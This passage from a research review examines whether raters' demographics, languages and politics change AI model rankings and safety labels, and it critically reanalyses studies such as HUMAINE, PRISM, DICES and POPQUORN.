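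Prolific also sorted votes by judging style, based on whether a rater's answers on the four particular qualities all pointed to the overall winner, were partly ties, or included at least one contradiction. The association between a rater's group and judging style was very weak, with a Cramér's V of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect match). Each group's share of any style was within about a percentage point of what its size would predict.

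Neither statistic measures how much demographics explain the votes themselves. They probably explain little, since Prolific reports that nothing it knew about the raters helped much in predicting which response they would choose, but it does not give a figure.

Country could explain far less than 1% of the variance in votes and still produce the differences in ranking between the US and the UK. Prolific found that DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's top Qwen model ranked three to four places higher in the US, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models did so in the UK. If the 51 models' win rates were spread evenly over 30 percentage points, neighbouring models would be 0.6 points apart, and a gap of about 2 points between the countries would move a model three or four places. With two groups of equal size, a 2-point gap explains about 0.04% of the variance in votes, compared with 1% for the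 10-point gap in the earlier example.

Noise could also produce a gap of 2 points. The average model took part in about 2,000 of the decisive votes. If half came from each country, the difference between its two win rates would have a standard error of about 2 points. A single model's shift of three or four places would therefore be weak evidence. Related models moved in the same direction, which is more persuasive, and Prolific says the pattern has held as it added models. The company's live leaderboard now groups models into statistical tiers so that users don't read too much into exact ranks.

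Prolific has a commercial interest in these findings, because its website offers AI developers "demographically specified evaluators". A finding that age groups disagree supports that business. The claim that one can infer little about individuals from their demographics could hurt it, which makes the claim somewhat more credible. However, the June report also promotes the company's next project, measuring raters' psychology instead of their demographics.

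### PRISM: topics, ranks and simulated choices

HUMAINE covers two countries. For PRISM, an earlier study, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in November and December 2023. About 600 of the participants made up representative samples of Britain and the United States. White, Western and educated people were still overrepresented in the full group, and everyone had to speak English.

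Participants wrote an opening message, used PRISM's slider to rate replies from up to four models, and then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. Kirk and colleagues asked each person for two conversations on any subject, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial in their community. They also told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, since raters often favour longer answers.

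The team first examined who raises which topics. Software sorted 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics and left the rest unassigned. The researchers then estimated how gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion affect the chance of raising each topic, holding the type of conversation constant. About 11% of the estimated effects were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did. Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region did.

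Despite these differences, most topics attracted a mixture of people. Among small clusters of very similar messages, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random selection would make them. For instance, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists.

Kirk and colleagues then ranked the models within different groups. Their method resembles a random walk between models in which each step tends to lead to one that beats the current model. Models visited more often score higher. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa.

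However, when the researchers drew random samples of 100 people, the results were too noisy to separate the top ten models clearly. About 900 participants came from outside the two representative samples, so each regional group is fairly small. The seven-place shifts are also among the largest the researchers found across many groups and 21 models, and the largest of many noisy differences usually overstate the true differences.

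How well a model did also depended on the subject of the conversation. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in conversations with no set theme, while the opposite was true of Claude 2. GPT models ranked significantly lower than on Chatbot Arena. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the different subjects, more varied raters or different incentives may explain this, but their data cannot separate these causes.

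In a third analysis, they simulated a few people choosing a model for everyone. They drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the American sample, or 100 people from a single group (men, White people, or people aged 45 or over). They then assigned the model with the highest average rating in the draw to the whole population, and calculated how well it suited various parts of that population, using either people's average rating of the model or the share who had rated it highest in an opening turn. They repeated the draws many times.

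Smaller draws of raters were more likely to lead to the choice of a worse model. All-male draws led to worse results for the whole sample than mixed draws of the same size. All-White draws appeared to produce better results than mixed draws for the population as a whole but to leave non-White people worse off. A team that checks only the average would not notice when a minority is worse off in this way.

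No choice of model satisfied most people, since even the most popular one was the favourite only 45% of the time when people saw it next to three others. The simulation drew both the people who chose and the people affected from the same small sample, so it is better at showing how selection can harm people outside the group that chose than at predicting the size of the harm. The models of 2023 also differed more obviously in quality than today's leading models do.

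### When different people ask different questions

A model can have different win rates in two groups with identical tastes if the groups raise different topics. Suppose everyone, young or old, prefers model X 60% of the time when the subject is cooking and 40% of the time when it is politics. If 70% of older people's conversations are about cooking and 70% of younger people's are about politics, then X wins 54% of older people's votes and 46% of younger people's. An analyst who looks only at age would find an 8-point gap and might conclude that older people like X's answers better.

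Kirk and colleagues acknowledge the problem in PRISM and, to reduce it, ranked models using only the 1,246 participants who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation. This stops one group from contributing more of the controversial conversations, but people may still differ in what they consider controversial, from abortion to local planning rules. It is also somewhat reassuring that topics overlapped and that people still rated replies differently when their opening messages were nearly the same.

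HUMAINE has the same weakness, because its participants also chose their own topics. Petrova and colleagues sorted the conversations by subject and task, but their ranking model includes neither. Some of the 2.8-place shift by age may therefore reflect differences in what older and younger people ask about. In its launch report, Prolific listed the interaction of topics and demographics as a subject for further study.

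Whether it matters that groups ask about different topics depends on what the ranking is for. A company choosing one model for its customers wants to know which model serves each group best on the questions that group asks, so the ranking should reflect those topics. A researcher who wants to know whether older and younger people judge the same answer differently needs to separate the effect of topic from differences in judgment. Topic differences should matter less for training a reward model, which scores each response to a given prompt. If people agree about what makes a good cooking answer, the reward model can learn this from any group that asks about cooking.

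### How consistent individual raters are

Demographics cannot explain differences that come from a rater's own inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in PRISM in which one person twice rated the same model's identical response to an identical prompt and gave scores 15 to 90 points apart on the 100-point scale. The researchers searched for gaps of at least 15 points, so these cases show that large inconsistencies occur but not how common they are.

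Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM's participants back about two years later for a follow-up study, *PRISM-X*, and 530 took part. In each round, participants talked with four models side by side, then ranked them and rated them on a scale. The model a participant rated highest was also the one they ranked first in only 68.8% of rounds. Some of the apparent disagreement between people in a single vote is probably this kind of inconsistency within each person's own answers.

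The researchers had used the original PRISM ratings to train two versions of a small Llama model. One was trained on everyone's pooled ratings, and the other also adapted to each participant's own earlier ratings. After the opening message, participants chose the personalised version 31.8% of the time, the pooled version 28.5% and the original Llama 22%. They chose a Llama model that was given a written description of the participant the remaining 17.7% of the time. For some people this description contained only demographics, and for others it also summarised their preferences. This model also wrote the shortest answers, which largely explains why participants chose it least often.

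After full conversations, participants rated the personalised version only about 1.5 points out of 100 above the pooled one. If people's own past ratings add so little, their age or country would probably add even less with the same method. However, the small difference may reflect the training data more than people's tastes, because Zhang and colleagues found that the responses in PRISM were too similar for standard training methods to learn differing values from them.

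### Groups that prefer opposite models

A ranking can hide disagreement because it forces all votes into one order. *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the maximal lottery, a method from voting theory. It gives each model a probability of selection, such that a model drawn from the lottery wins at least half the time, on average, against any single opponent. If one model beats every other, it gets the whole probability. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the lottery divides the probability among all three.

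An ordinary maximal lottery still pools everyone's votes, so it can favour a model that does badly with a minority. Khalaf and colleagues therefore developed a robust version that chooses the probabilities with the best guarantee for the worst-off mixture of groups. They applied it to Arena votes in English, Polish, Russian and Chinese, grouping the votes by prompt language because Arena's data has no demographic details. The ordinary lottery assigned all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one divided it among four models.

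They also measured how often language groups prefer opposite models. For each pair of models, they drew two language groups at random, weighted by their number of votes, and calculated the chance that the majorities in the two groups preferred different models. This chance was 42% to 47% for the five most disputed pairs. The numbers below are the votes available in each language.

| First and second model | Languages preferring the first | Languages preferring the second | Reversal rate |
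|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Opus 4 | Chinese 5, Polish 17, Russian 10 | English 54 | 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 | Chinese 8, Polish 13, Russian 13 | English 64 | 45.3% |
| Mistral Medium, Llama 4 Maverick | English 127 | Chinese 19, Polish 30, Russian 14 | 44.3% |
| o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro | English 115 | Chinese 10, Polish 28, Russian 11 | 41.9% |
| Qwen3 30B, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Chinese 10, Polish 20 | English 64, Russian 8 | 41.5% |

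These rates are less dramatic than they look, because they don't depend on how strongly each language group prefers its favourite. A language that splits 51 to 49 counts as much as one that splits 90 to 10. If a share *s* of the votes comes from languages that prefer the first model, the chance of drawing two opposed groups is 2*s*(1 − *s*), which can never exceed 50%. In the first pair, 32 of the 86 votes come from such languages, and 2 × 0.372 × 0.628 gives the reported 46.7%. The same formula reproduces the other four rates.

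The groups are also tiny. With five Chinese votes, a single voter can decide which model wins in Chinese. If two models were equally good in every language, the model that lost in English would win in all three smaller languages about one time in eight. Khalaf and colleagues examined 23 models, which form 253 pairs, so chance could easily have produced several patterns like those at the top of the table.

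Their tests on votes they had set aside are better evidence. On these votes, robust lotteries raised the win rate of the worst-off group, both for Arena's languages and for HUMAINE's ethnic groups, and modestly lowered the win rates of the best-off groups. Differences that were pure noise in the original votes would not have carried over to the votes set aside. But spreading probability over several models also protects against overfitting, so the improvement may not come entirely from real differences between groups.

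In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models. When they ranked the models separately by language family, each of the overall top five moved by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok 4 came last among speakers of Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Scores were also about a hundred times more spread out within languages than overall, which the researchers took as a sign that people who share a language agree with each other.

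Small samples are a more likely explanation for much of that spread. Moondra and colleagues included groups with as few as 50 votes, but connecting 52 models takes at least 51 comparisons. When a model has won or lost all of its few votes, its Bradley–Terry score goes towards plus or minus infinity. Increasing even a 100-point spread a hundredfold gives 10,000 points, or odds of 10²⁵ to 1 that the top model beats the bottom one, and no group of people is that unanimous. The researchers also plotted randomly formed groups, which had a much smaller spread. This is the right kind of check, but it is fair only if the random groups are as small as the language groups.

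Prompt language raises a problem similar to that of topic. A model may write worse Polish than English, so Polish speakers might rank it lower than English speakers do because they receive worse answers, even if both groups have the same taste.

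## Representative surveys in which everyone judges the same responses

Researchers can remove the effect of topic choice by showing everyone the same prompts and responses. If older and younger people still choose differently, the cause must be how they judge. Using the same texts for everyone also gives each text more ratings. Zhang and colleagues showed each participant in their five-country survey 20 of 60 prompts, so about 1,000 people per country judged each one. That gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for a country, and 6 points for a group that makes up a quarter of it.

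YouGov's samples of 3,000 people per country are representative, so they also support conclusions about each country's adults, not only about people who happen to visit a website.

### Choices in five countries

The prompts covered everyday uses of a chatbot, from "Who were the Normans?" to a request for help in talking to one's mother. Participants in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among four short responses to each prompt. Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, where most of the researchers worked, wrote all four. One was its ordinary answer. It wrote the other three under a different instruction, and of these, two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

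For 70% of the prompts, the values came from two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance. Choosing a traditional or survival response scored 0, a balanced response 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression response 1. Each person's position on a scale was their average score.

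In every country, people's positions spread widely around the middle, and the five distributions looked much alike. This is surprising because the same scales separate countries well in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because they asked about everyday subjects such as travel plans and blog headlines, while the older survey covers God, abortion and national pride. The samples would also allow comparisons by age and education, but the researchers report choices only by country.

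Some of the spread within countries is probably noise. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two scales, and the main analysis excludes every choice of Llama's ordinary answer. Americans chose that answer 61% of the time, so a typical American's position is based on five or six choices, or about three per scale if the scales had equal numbers of prompts. If people picked at random among the three remaining responses, their positions would still have a standard deviation of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. National averages are much less noisy, though random choices would pull all of them towards the middle and make the countries look more alike than they are.

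People chose the ordinary answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Country accounts for about 3% of the variance in that choice, even though the gap between Americans and Indians is 26 points. Indian participants may have liked the ordinary answer less, or they may have had weaker preferences among the four answers, which would bring their rate closer to the 25% expected from random choice. Translation may also have played a part, although half of the Indian participants read the responses in English.

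### How similar answers hide group differences

Zhang and colleagues then put the same prompts to 21 AI models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged each answer against the balanced response that people had seen. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression sides. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

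The paper's best-known result is that the English answers matched only 41% of people's preference scores. The researchers took the lowest model score on each of the two scales and counted the people who scored at or above both. This figure is rough, and the direction of the models' lean is better established than the exact share of people it leaves out. People's scores are noisy, and the judge rarely called ties, so a model answer only slightly more secular than the balanced response could count as fully secular. The other 59% didn't necessarily dislike what models write, since Llama's ordinary answer was by far the most popular choice in the United States.

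If all the candidate answers lean the same way, people cannot express their different values by choosing among them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of users who tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, the data will show no disagreement about religion.

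In the researchers' tests, a set of four ordinary answers from one model contained at least one traditional answer 15% of the time, on average. Suppose that model X gives a religious reply in 15% of comparisons and its rival never does. If 70% of group A and 30% of group B prefer a religious reply to a secular one, and both groups split evenly between two secular replies, X wins 53% of group A's votes and 47% of group B's. Group membership then explains about 0.4% of the variance in votes. If X gave religious replies 60% of the time and both groups' preferences stayed the same, the gap would grow from 6 points to 24, and group membership would explain nearly 6% of the variance.

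A low figure for variance explained, such as the 1% in Prolific's report, therefore depends partly on which answers people had to choose from. This is acceptable for a leaderboard, because if the competing models give much the same answers, the mix of raters matters less for ranking them. It is a bigger problem for training, because the developer wants to learn which answers people would prefer, including answers that the current model seldom gives. A developer who finds no group differences in such data may conclude that a balanced pool is unnecessary, when the answers were just too similar for raters to disagree about.

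### An experiment with more varied answers

To test how much the candidate answers matter, Zhang and colleagues took the opening prompts from PRISM and built three training sets with different answers. The first had four answers to each prompt, drawn independently from one Llama model. The second kept PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models. For the third, they asked one Llama model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the share of answer sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%.

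A GPT-4o judge, rather than people, labelled these training sets by choosing the answers that best expressed a given value, such as tradition. The researchers trained two Llama models on these choices and had the same judge compare the trained models' answers with those of the original models. A 50% win rate means training had no effect. The figures below are for the larger model, trained with direct preference optimization, a common method that uses pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

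| Value the judge favoured | One model, independent answers | 21 models, original answers | One model, varied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

The paper summarizes the results for all its training methods as a rise from near chance to around 70–90%. Of the 24 models trained on varied answers, 16 landed in that range, one reached 96%, and most of those trained towards secular-rational values stayed between 55% and 64%. Giving a model examples in its prompt worked less reliably than training it. Models nearly always learned more from one model's varied answers than from the original answers of 21 models, so making the answers differ is more useful than adding more models to a comparison.

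The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, so its errors matter little for the comparison between training sets. However, a judge that judges every answer by one value is much more consistent than a person, who also cares about accuracy, length and tone. The experiment shows that similar answers can prevent a model from learning a preference, but not how strongly real demographic groups would disagree about more varied ones.

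The researchers used the same approach to collect the Community Alignment dataset from people. Its 3,603 raters followed their own opinions, and at least ten of them judged the responses to each of 2,582 shared prompts. Recruiting a balanced pool was difficult, even at $28 to $90 an hour. In India, 69% of the raters were men and 74% were under 35. Many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the rating software. The researchers selected 2,215 people who were roughly balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but they gave up on balancing education, partly because everyone had to know some English. About three-quarters of the Americans in this balanced group had finished a post-secondary course, and only 9% had no education beyond secondary school. Showing raters varied responses cannot reveal the preferences of people who were not recruited.

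### Perceived political slant

People with opposed political views can openly disagree about the same answer to a political question. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied whether Americans see political slant in what AI models write. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, according to Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025). The questions, such as whether to keep the death penalty, were more about values than facts. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) gives totals of 10,007 people and 180,126 evaluations, or about 18 per person.

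Respondents compared two answers without knowing which models had written them. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer says the team asked whether one answer was more biased, both were biased, or neither was, and then which direction the bias leaned.

Republicans and Democrats mostly agreed on the direction of the slant. On 18 of the 30 questions, both saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant and saw it in models from all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in models from seven. Respondents perceived the most slant in OpenAI's models, on average four times as much as in Google's. They saw OpenAI's o3 as leaning towards the Democrats on 27 topics and as having no lean on three. They saw no lean in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 21 topics, a Democratic lean on six and a Republican lean on three.

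A survey with too many Republicans would therefore exaggerate how slanted the models look to the public. It would probably have less effect on which company looks most slanted, since members of both parties ranked Elon Musk's company xAI second. An unbalanced pool can distort a level, as in the vaccine surveys, while leaving a comparison nearly intact, as in the survey experiments.

In the essay *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a second round from late summer 2025 and calls its sample representative of Americans. Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw it in three of the five major models. Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that respondents judged unslanted. Hall concludes that people in general want neutral answers, but the same pattern could also arise if people call answers slanted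 because they dislike them. The original study provides better evidence because the researchers changed the answers by instructing the models to be neutral. Polarization Research Lab reports that this reduced the slant people perceived, especially among Republicans, and raised their satisfaction.

These studies measure how readers perceive answers, not whether the answers are correct. Hall acknowledged to Harrison that users may find a false answer neutral or a correct one biased.

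### Approval from opposing sides

A newer survey asks people whether they approve of an answer, which is closer to an ordinary preference rating. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) recruited 7,434 Americans through Prolific and prepared 1,600 responses to questions on 20 divisive issues, mostly adapted from Reddit posts. Each participant stated a position on four of the issues, then rated one randomly chosen response on each.

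The sample isn't representative. Its quotas were 45% conservative, 15% moderate and 40% liberal, and the researchers had to raise the payment from $2.25 to $3 to recruit enough conservatives. Most participants were women, and the average age was 40. Random assignment still allows fair comparisons of responses within each side of an issue.

Five models answered in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer supporting each side of the issue and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each. The figures below show average approval, from 0 to 1, among people on the more conservative and more liberal sides of each issue.

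| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Gemini, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Llama, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

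On the same issues, the two groups' ratings are 0.28 apart for one kind of answer and 0.01 apart for another. The gap can also be small when approval is low, as it is for Grok. Stray and colleagues conclude that people who disagree about an issue can still agree on a good answer, and every issue had at least one response that scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answer did not always succeed. On abortion, for example, people on the conservative side rated it 0.26 lower than an answer that argued their own case.

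The political mix of the raters could also change which model wins on the usual answers. People on the liberal side rated GPT's highest of the five, while people on the conservative side preferred Claude's. With equal numbers from each side, Claude leads by 0.67 to 0.66. Based on the rounded averages, GPT would overtake Claude once about two-thirds of the raters came from the liberal side. This threshold is uncertain because GPT's lead among liberals is only 0.02.

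By contrast, age, sex, ethnicity, student status and employment had small effects on approval that were almost always indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that demographic groups approve of responses about equally overall, after accounting for which side people are on. The analysis doesn't test whether they like the same responses. If younger people preferred GPT and older people preferred Claude by the same amount, the estimated effect of age could still be zero.

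A political quota with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives doesn't guarantee a balance of opinions on a particular issue either. Most participants took the liberal side on some of their four issues and the conservative side on others, and views on labor unions and the death penalty followed the usual left–right divide only loosely.

### From divisive questions to daily use

Both teams chose material to bring out disagreement. Zhang and colleagues first ran a pilot with about 200 people per country, gave priority to the two value scales on which preferences varied most, and kept the sets of responses that differed most clearly. Stray and colleagues picked issues on which American opinion is most divided. Both studies therefore show how large group differences can be when the answers differ in values, but they don't measure how large those differences are in ordinary chatbot use.

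Suppose that one conversation in twenty concerns a contested political issue, and that the two sides agree about everything else. Averaged over all conversations, GPT's gap of 0.12 would shrink to 0.006, and the gap of 0.28 for one-sided answers would shrink to 0.014. The real gaps may shrink less, because ordinary subjects such as raising children or caring for a parent can also touch on values. A company may also care more about a user's anger over one political answer than about mild satisfaction with nineteen other answers.

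Having everyone judge the same responses could also hide differences that matter in daily use. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people may judge answers to their own questions by different criteria. Stray and colleagues limited answers to about 150 words and removed bold type and headings so that participants would judge content rather than presentation. If age groups differ mainly in how much detail or formatting they like, a survey like this would miss most of that difference.

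## Safety and offence labels given by many raters to the same text

Besides asking which answer people prefer, AI developers ask raters whether a response is unsafe or how offensive a comment is. They use these labels to test chatbots and to train them to avoid harmful content. Most such datasets have only three to five labels per text, enough to find a majority but too few to show whether groups disagree. A few have far more, in one case over 100 for every conversation.

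### Separating texts, groups and individuals

When two raters disagree about a text, they may belong to groups with different views, or they may be two people who would disagree whatever their backgrounds. Researchers can separate these explanations if many people label each text and each person labels many texts. The usual tool is a multilevel model, which treats each rating as a sum:

rating = μ + text + group + (group × text) + rater + residual

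Here μ is the average of all ratings, and every other term moves a rating up or down from that average. The model estimates how much each of these other terms varies.

| Term | What a large variance means |
|---|---|
| Text | Everyone rates some texts more harshly than others |
| Group | Some groups are harsher than others across all texts |
| Group × text | Groups disagree about particular texts |
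| Rater | People in the same group differ in severity, their general tendency to be harsh or lenient |
| Residual | Individuals react differently to particular texts, or make mistakes |

Two groups can flag the same share of texts and still disagree about which ones to flag. The group variance is then zero, and the disagreement appears only in the group × text term.

Differences between raters limit how precisely anyone can compare groups. Suppose people's personal rates of calling texts unsafe have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The gap between two groups of 20 people then has a standard error of about 6 points, even if each person labels a very large number of texts. More texts improve the estimate for those 40 people, but not for the groups they come from.

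### Judging the safety of chatbot conversations

The best-known dataset of this kind is DICES, from Google and two British universities. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans each judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. After removing 19 raters for careless work, such as finishing suspiciously fast, they had 36,400 ratings from 104 people: 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters. Nearly half belonged to the youngest of three age groups.

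Raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A "yes" to any question made the overall label "unsafe", which happened in 33% of ratings. The majority of raters disagreed with Google's safety expert on 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of these, the expert had called the conversation unsafe and the majority had not.

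In 2025, researchers reanalysed the ratings with a Rasch model, which estimates the severity of raters and the difficulty of texts on one scale. Asian raters had flagged 39.1% of the conversations as unsafe and White raters 28.7%, while the other raters averaged 33.9%. The difference between Asian and White raters is as large as the gap between younger and older people in the earlier example of model X, and it also explains only about 1% of the variance in the two groups' labels.

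These two groups gave about 16,000 ratings. If the ratings were all independent, the 10-point gap would be about 14 times its standard error. But they came from only 46 people, and once the model allowed for some raters being more severe than others, the difference was just over twice its standard error (p = 0.025). The model estimated that a White rater's odds of flagging a conversation were about a third of an Asian rater's, with a 95% interval for the odds ratio of 0.14 to 0.88. Strictly, that estimate applies to conversations about gender and sexuality, the model's reference topic. The effects of age and gender were small and not significant.

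The rule for combining answers may also enlarge the gap. If answers to the 16 questions were independent, a rater who answers "yes" to 2% of them would call 28% of conversations unsafe, and one who answers "yes" to 3% would call 39% unsafe. Real answers are correlated, so this calculation exaggerates the effect. Still, a slightly greater readiness to answer "yes" could look like a substantial difference of opinion about safety.

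### Combinations of traits

*Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García et al., 2024) added the other part of DICES, in which raters in the United States and India judged 990 more conversations, for a total of 101,286 ratings from 252 people. Its multilevel model had terms for conversations and individual raters, and allowed the effects of gender, age and education to differ by ethnicity. The estimates below are in units of the residual standard deviation, and positive numbers mean more "unsafe" labels.

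| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| White women and White men | 0.20 | −0.17 to 0.59 |
| Additional gender difference among East Asian raters | −0.78 | −1.46 to −0.13 |
| Additional gender difference among South Asian raters | 0.50 | −0.07 to 1.08 |
| South Asian men and White men | 0.23 | −0.21 to 0.67 |
| Age trend among White raters | −0.43 | −0.60 to −0.26 |

East Asian women flagged fewer conversations than East Asian men, while South Asian women probably flagged more than South Asian men. Analysing gender alone would have partly averaged out these differences. Only 24 raters were East Asian, so the estimate for East Asian women is based on very few people.

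The age trend is the clearest result in the table. The oldest White raters are about 0.6 below the youngest, enough to lower a 50% chance of flagging a conversation to about 27%. One passage in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the coefficients and the discussion both indicate that younger people flagged more. The trend appears weaker among Black, East Asian and Latino raters, and the Rasch analysis of the 350 conversations found no clear effect of age.

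The Indian raters allow only a rough comparison between countries, because Homan and colleagues replaced country with a "South Asian" category that mixes ethnicity and nationality. They also note that the conversations on which South Asian women disagreed most with other raters included some for which these women may have lacked the cultural context. An Indian rater who doesn't recognise an American reference may give a different label even when applying the same standard of safety.

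Small groups also affect the simpler comparison of Asian and White raters. Homan and colleagues estimated that South Asian raters were especially likely to flag the 350 conversations judged only by Americans, but their sample had only five South Asians living in the United States. If those five were among the 21 Asian raters and flagged 70% of conversations, the other 16 would have flagged about 29%, the same as White raters.

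*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that the chance of an Indigenous woman flagging a conversation rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 points for White women. These are model estimates from a sample with ten Indigenous raters. Both versions also report that Indigenous raters without a college education were about three times as likely as White raters to flag content, but the interval for that figure runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so it is compatible with no difference.

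Demographics and the round of data collection together explained 28% of the variance in the model. This share can't be attributed to demographics alone, because the last round used different conversations as well as different raters. Allowing traits to combine raised the 28% to only 30%, and the share explained by the whole model, including individual raters and conversations, stayed at 60%. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that the models with and without combinations had roughly the same predictive power.

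None of the main models included the group × text term from the formula above. The closest substitute was a version that let the effect of a conversation's severity, as judged by experts, differ by ethnicity. The analysis is therefore better at showing which groups generally rate more harshly than at finding the conversations on which groups disagree.

Removing careless raters might also have reduced the differences. Homan and colleagues looked for people who disagreed with others unusually often, then inspected their answers before deciding whether to exclude them. This reduces noise but could also exclude people with sincere minority views.

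### Whether diverse teams are more reliable

The 2025 Rasch analysis also simulated small teams of raters by drawing people from DICES and combining their labels by majority vote. The researchers tested 12 combinations of team size and ethnic mix. Reliability averaged 62.2% for teams of three, 65.8% for teams of six and 70.3% for teams of ten. A team's diversity had a correlation of 0.58 with its reliability, and the researchers concluded from this that diversity itself improves reliability. They recommended diverse teams of eight to ten people.

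The simulation doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of team size. The larger teams were also more diverse, and the correlation did not hold size constant. The best team, with four Asian, three White and three other raters, has the same score as the average for teams of ten, so it was probably the only team of ten in the test. There was no all-White or all-Asian team of ten to compare it with.

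Team size alone could produce this kind of improvement. Suppose all raters come from one group and each has a 60% chance of choosing the label the whole group would choose. The majority would choose that label 65% of the time in a team of three and 73% of the time in a team of nine. This increase is larger than the increase in the simulation between teams of those sizes. A fair test would compare diverse and homogeneous teams of equal size.

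Reliability would be a questionable measure of the benefit of a more diverse rater pool. Aroyo and colleagues report that a diverse pool of raters disagrees much more than usual. If groups really differ in their views of safety, adding a missing group can make the labels less consistent but more representative.

### Offence, politeness and reading

Other traits may matter for other tasks. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, built the POPQUORN dataset from 45,000 answers by 1,484 Americans, recruited through Prolific to match the population on sex, age and race. Among other tasks, 262 people scored the offensiveness of Reddit comments and 506 scored the politeness of work emails, both from 1 to 5, and 459 answered questions about a passage. The table gives differences in average scores after accounting for the text and the other traits. Reading scores run from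 0 to 1, and "n.s." marks differences that were not significant at the 5% level.

| Comparison | Offensiveness | Politeness | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | −0.02 (n.s.) | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Black and Asian | +0.18 | +0.19 | −0.09 |
| Hispanic and Asian | −0.41 | +0.06 (n.s.) | −0.15 |
| White and Asian | −0.10 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| Ages 50–54 and 18–25 | −0.14 | +0.31 | +0.12 |
| Ages 60–64 and 18–25 | +0.31 | +0.25 | 0.00 (n.s.) |
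| College and high school | −0.02 (n.s.) | −0.15 | +0.03 (n.s.) |
| Graduate degree and high school | +0.05 (n.s.) | −0.14 | +0.06 |

Race and age were related to ratings of both offensiveness and politeness, but education was clearly related only to politeness. People with degrees found the same emails less polite. A developer who balanced a rater pool only on the traits related to offensiveness would therefore miss education. People in their early sixties found comments more offensive than the youngest raters did, whereas in DICES younger raters probably flagged more conversations.

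Scores on the reading task varied with race, age and education, even though most of the questions had a correct answer. When people label long or complicated texts for safety, some of the disagreement between groups may therefore reflect differences in comprehension rather than opinion.

Many of the smaller differences are also less certain than reported. Pei and Jurgens accounted for differences between texts but not for some raters being harsher than others, and each rater gave about 50 ratings in the offensiveness and politeness tasks. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.1 after accounting for the texts, the real standard errors are about 2.4 times the reported ones. The difference in offensiveness ratings between Black and Asian raters would then fall from 4.1 standard errors to 1.7, which could plausibly be due to chance. The effect of a college degree on politeness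 ratings would fall from 9.4 standard errors to 3.9 and remain convincing.

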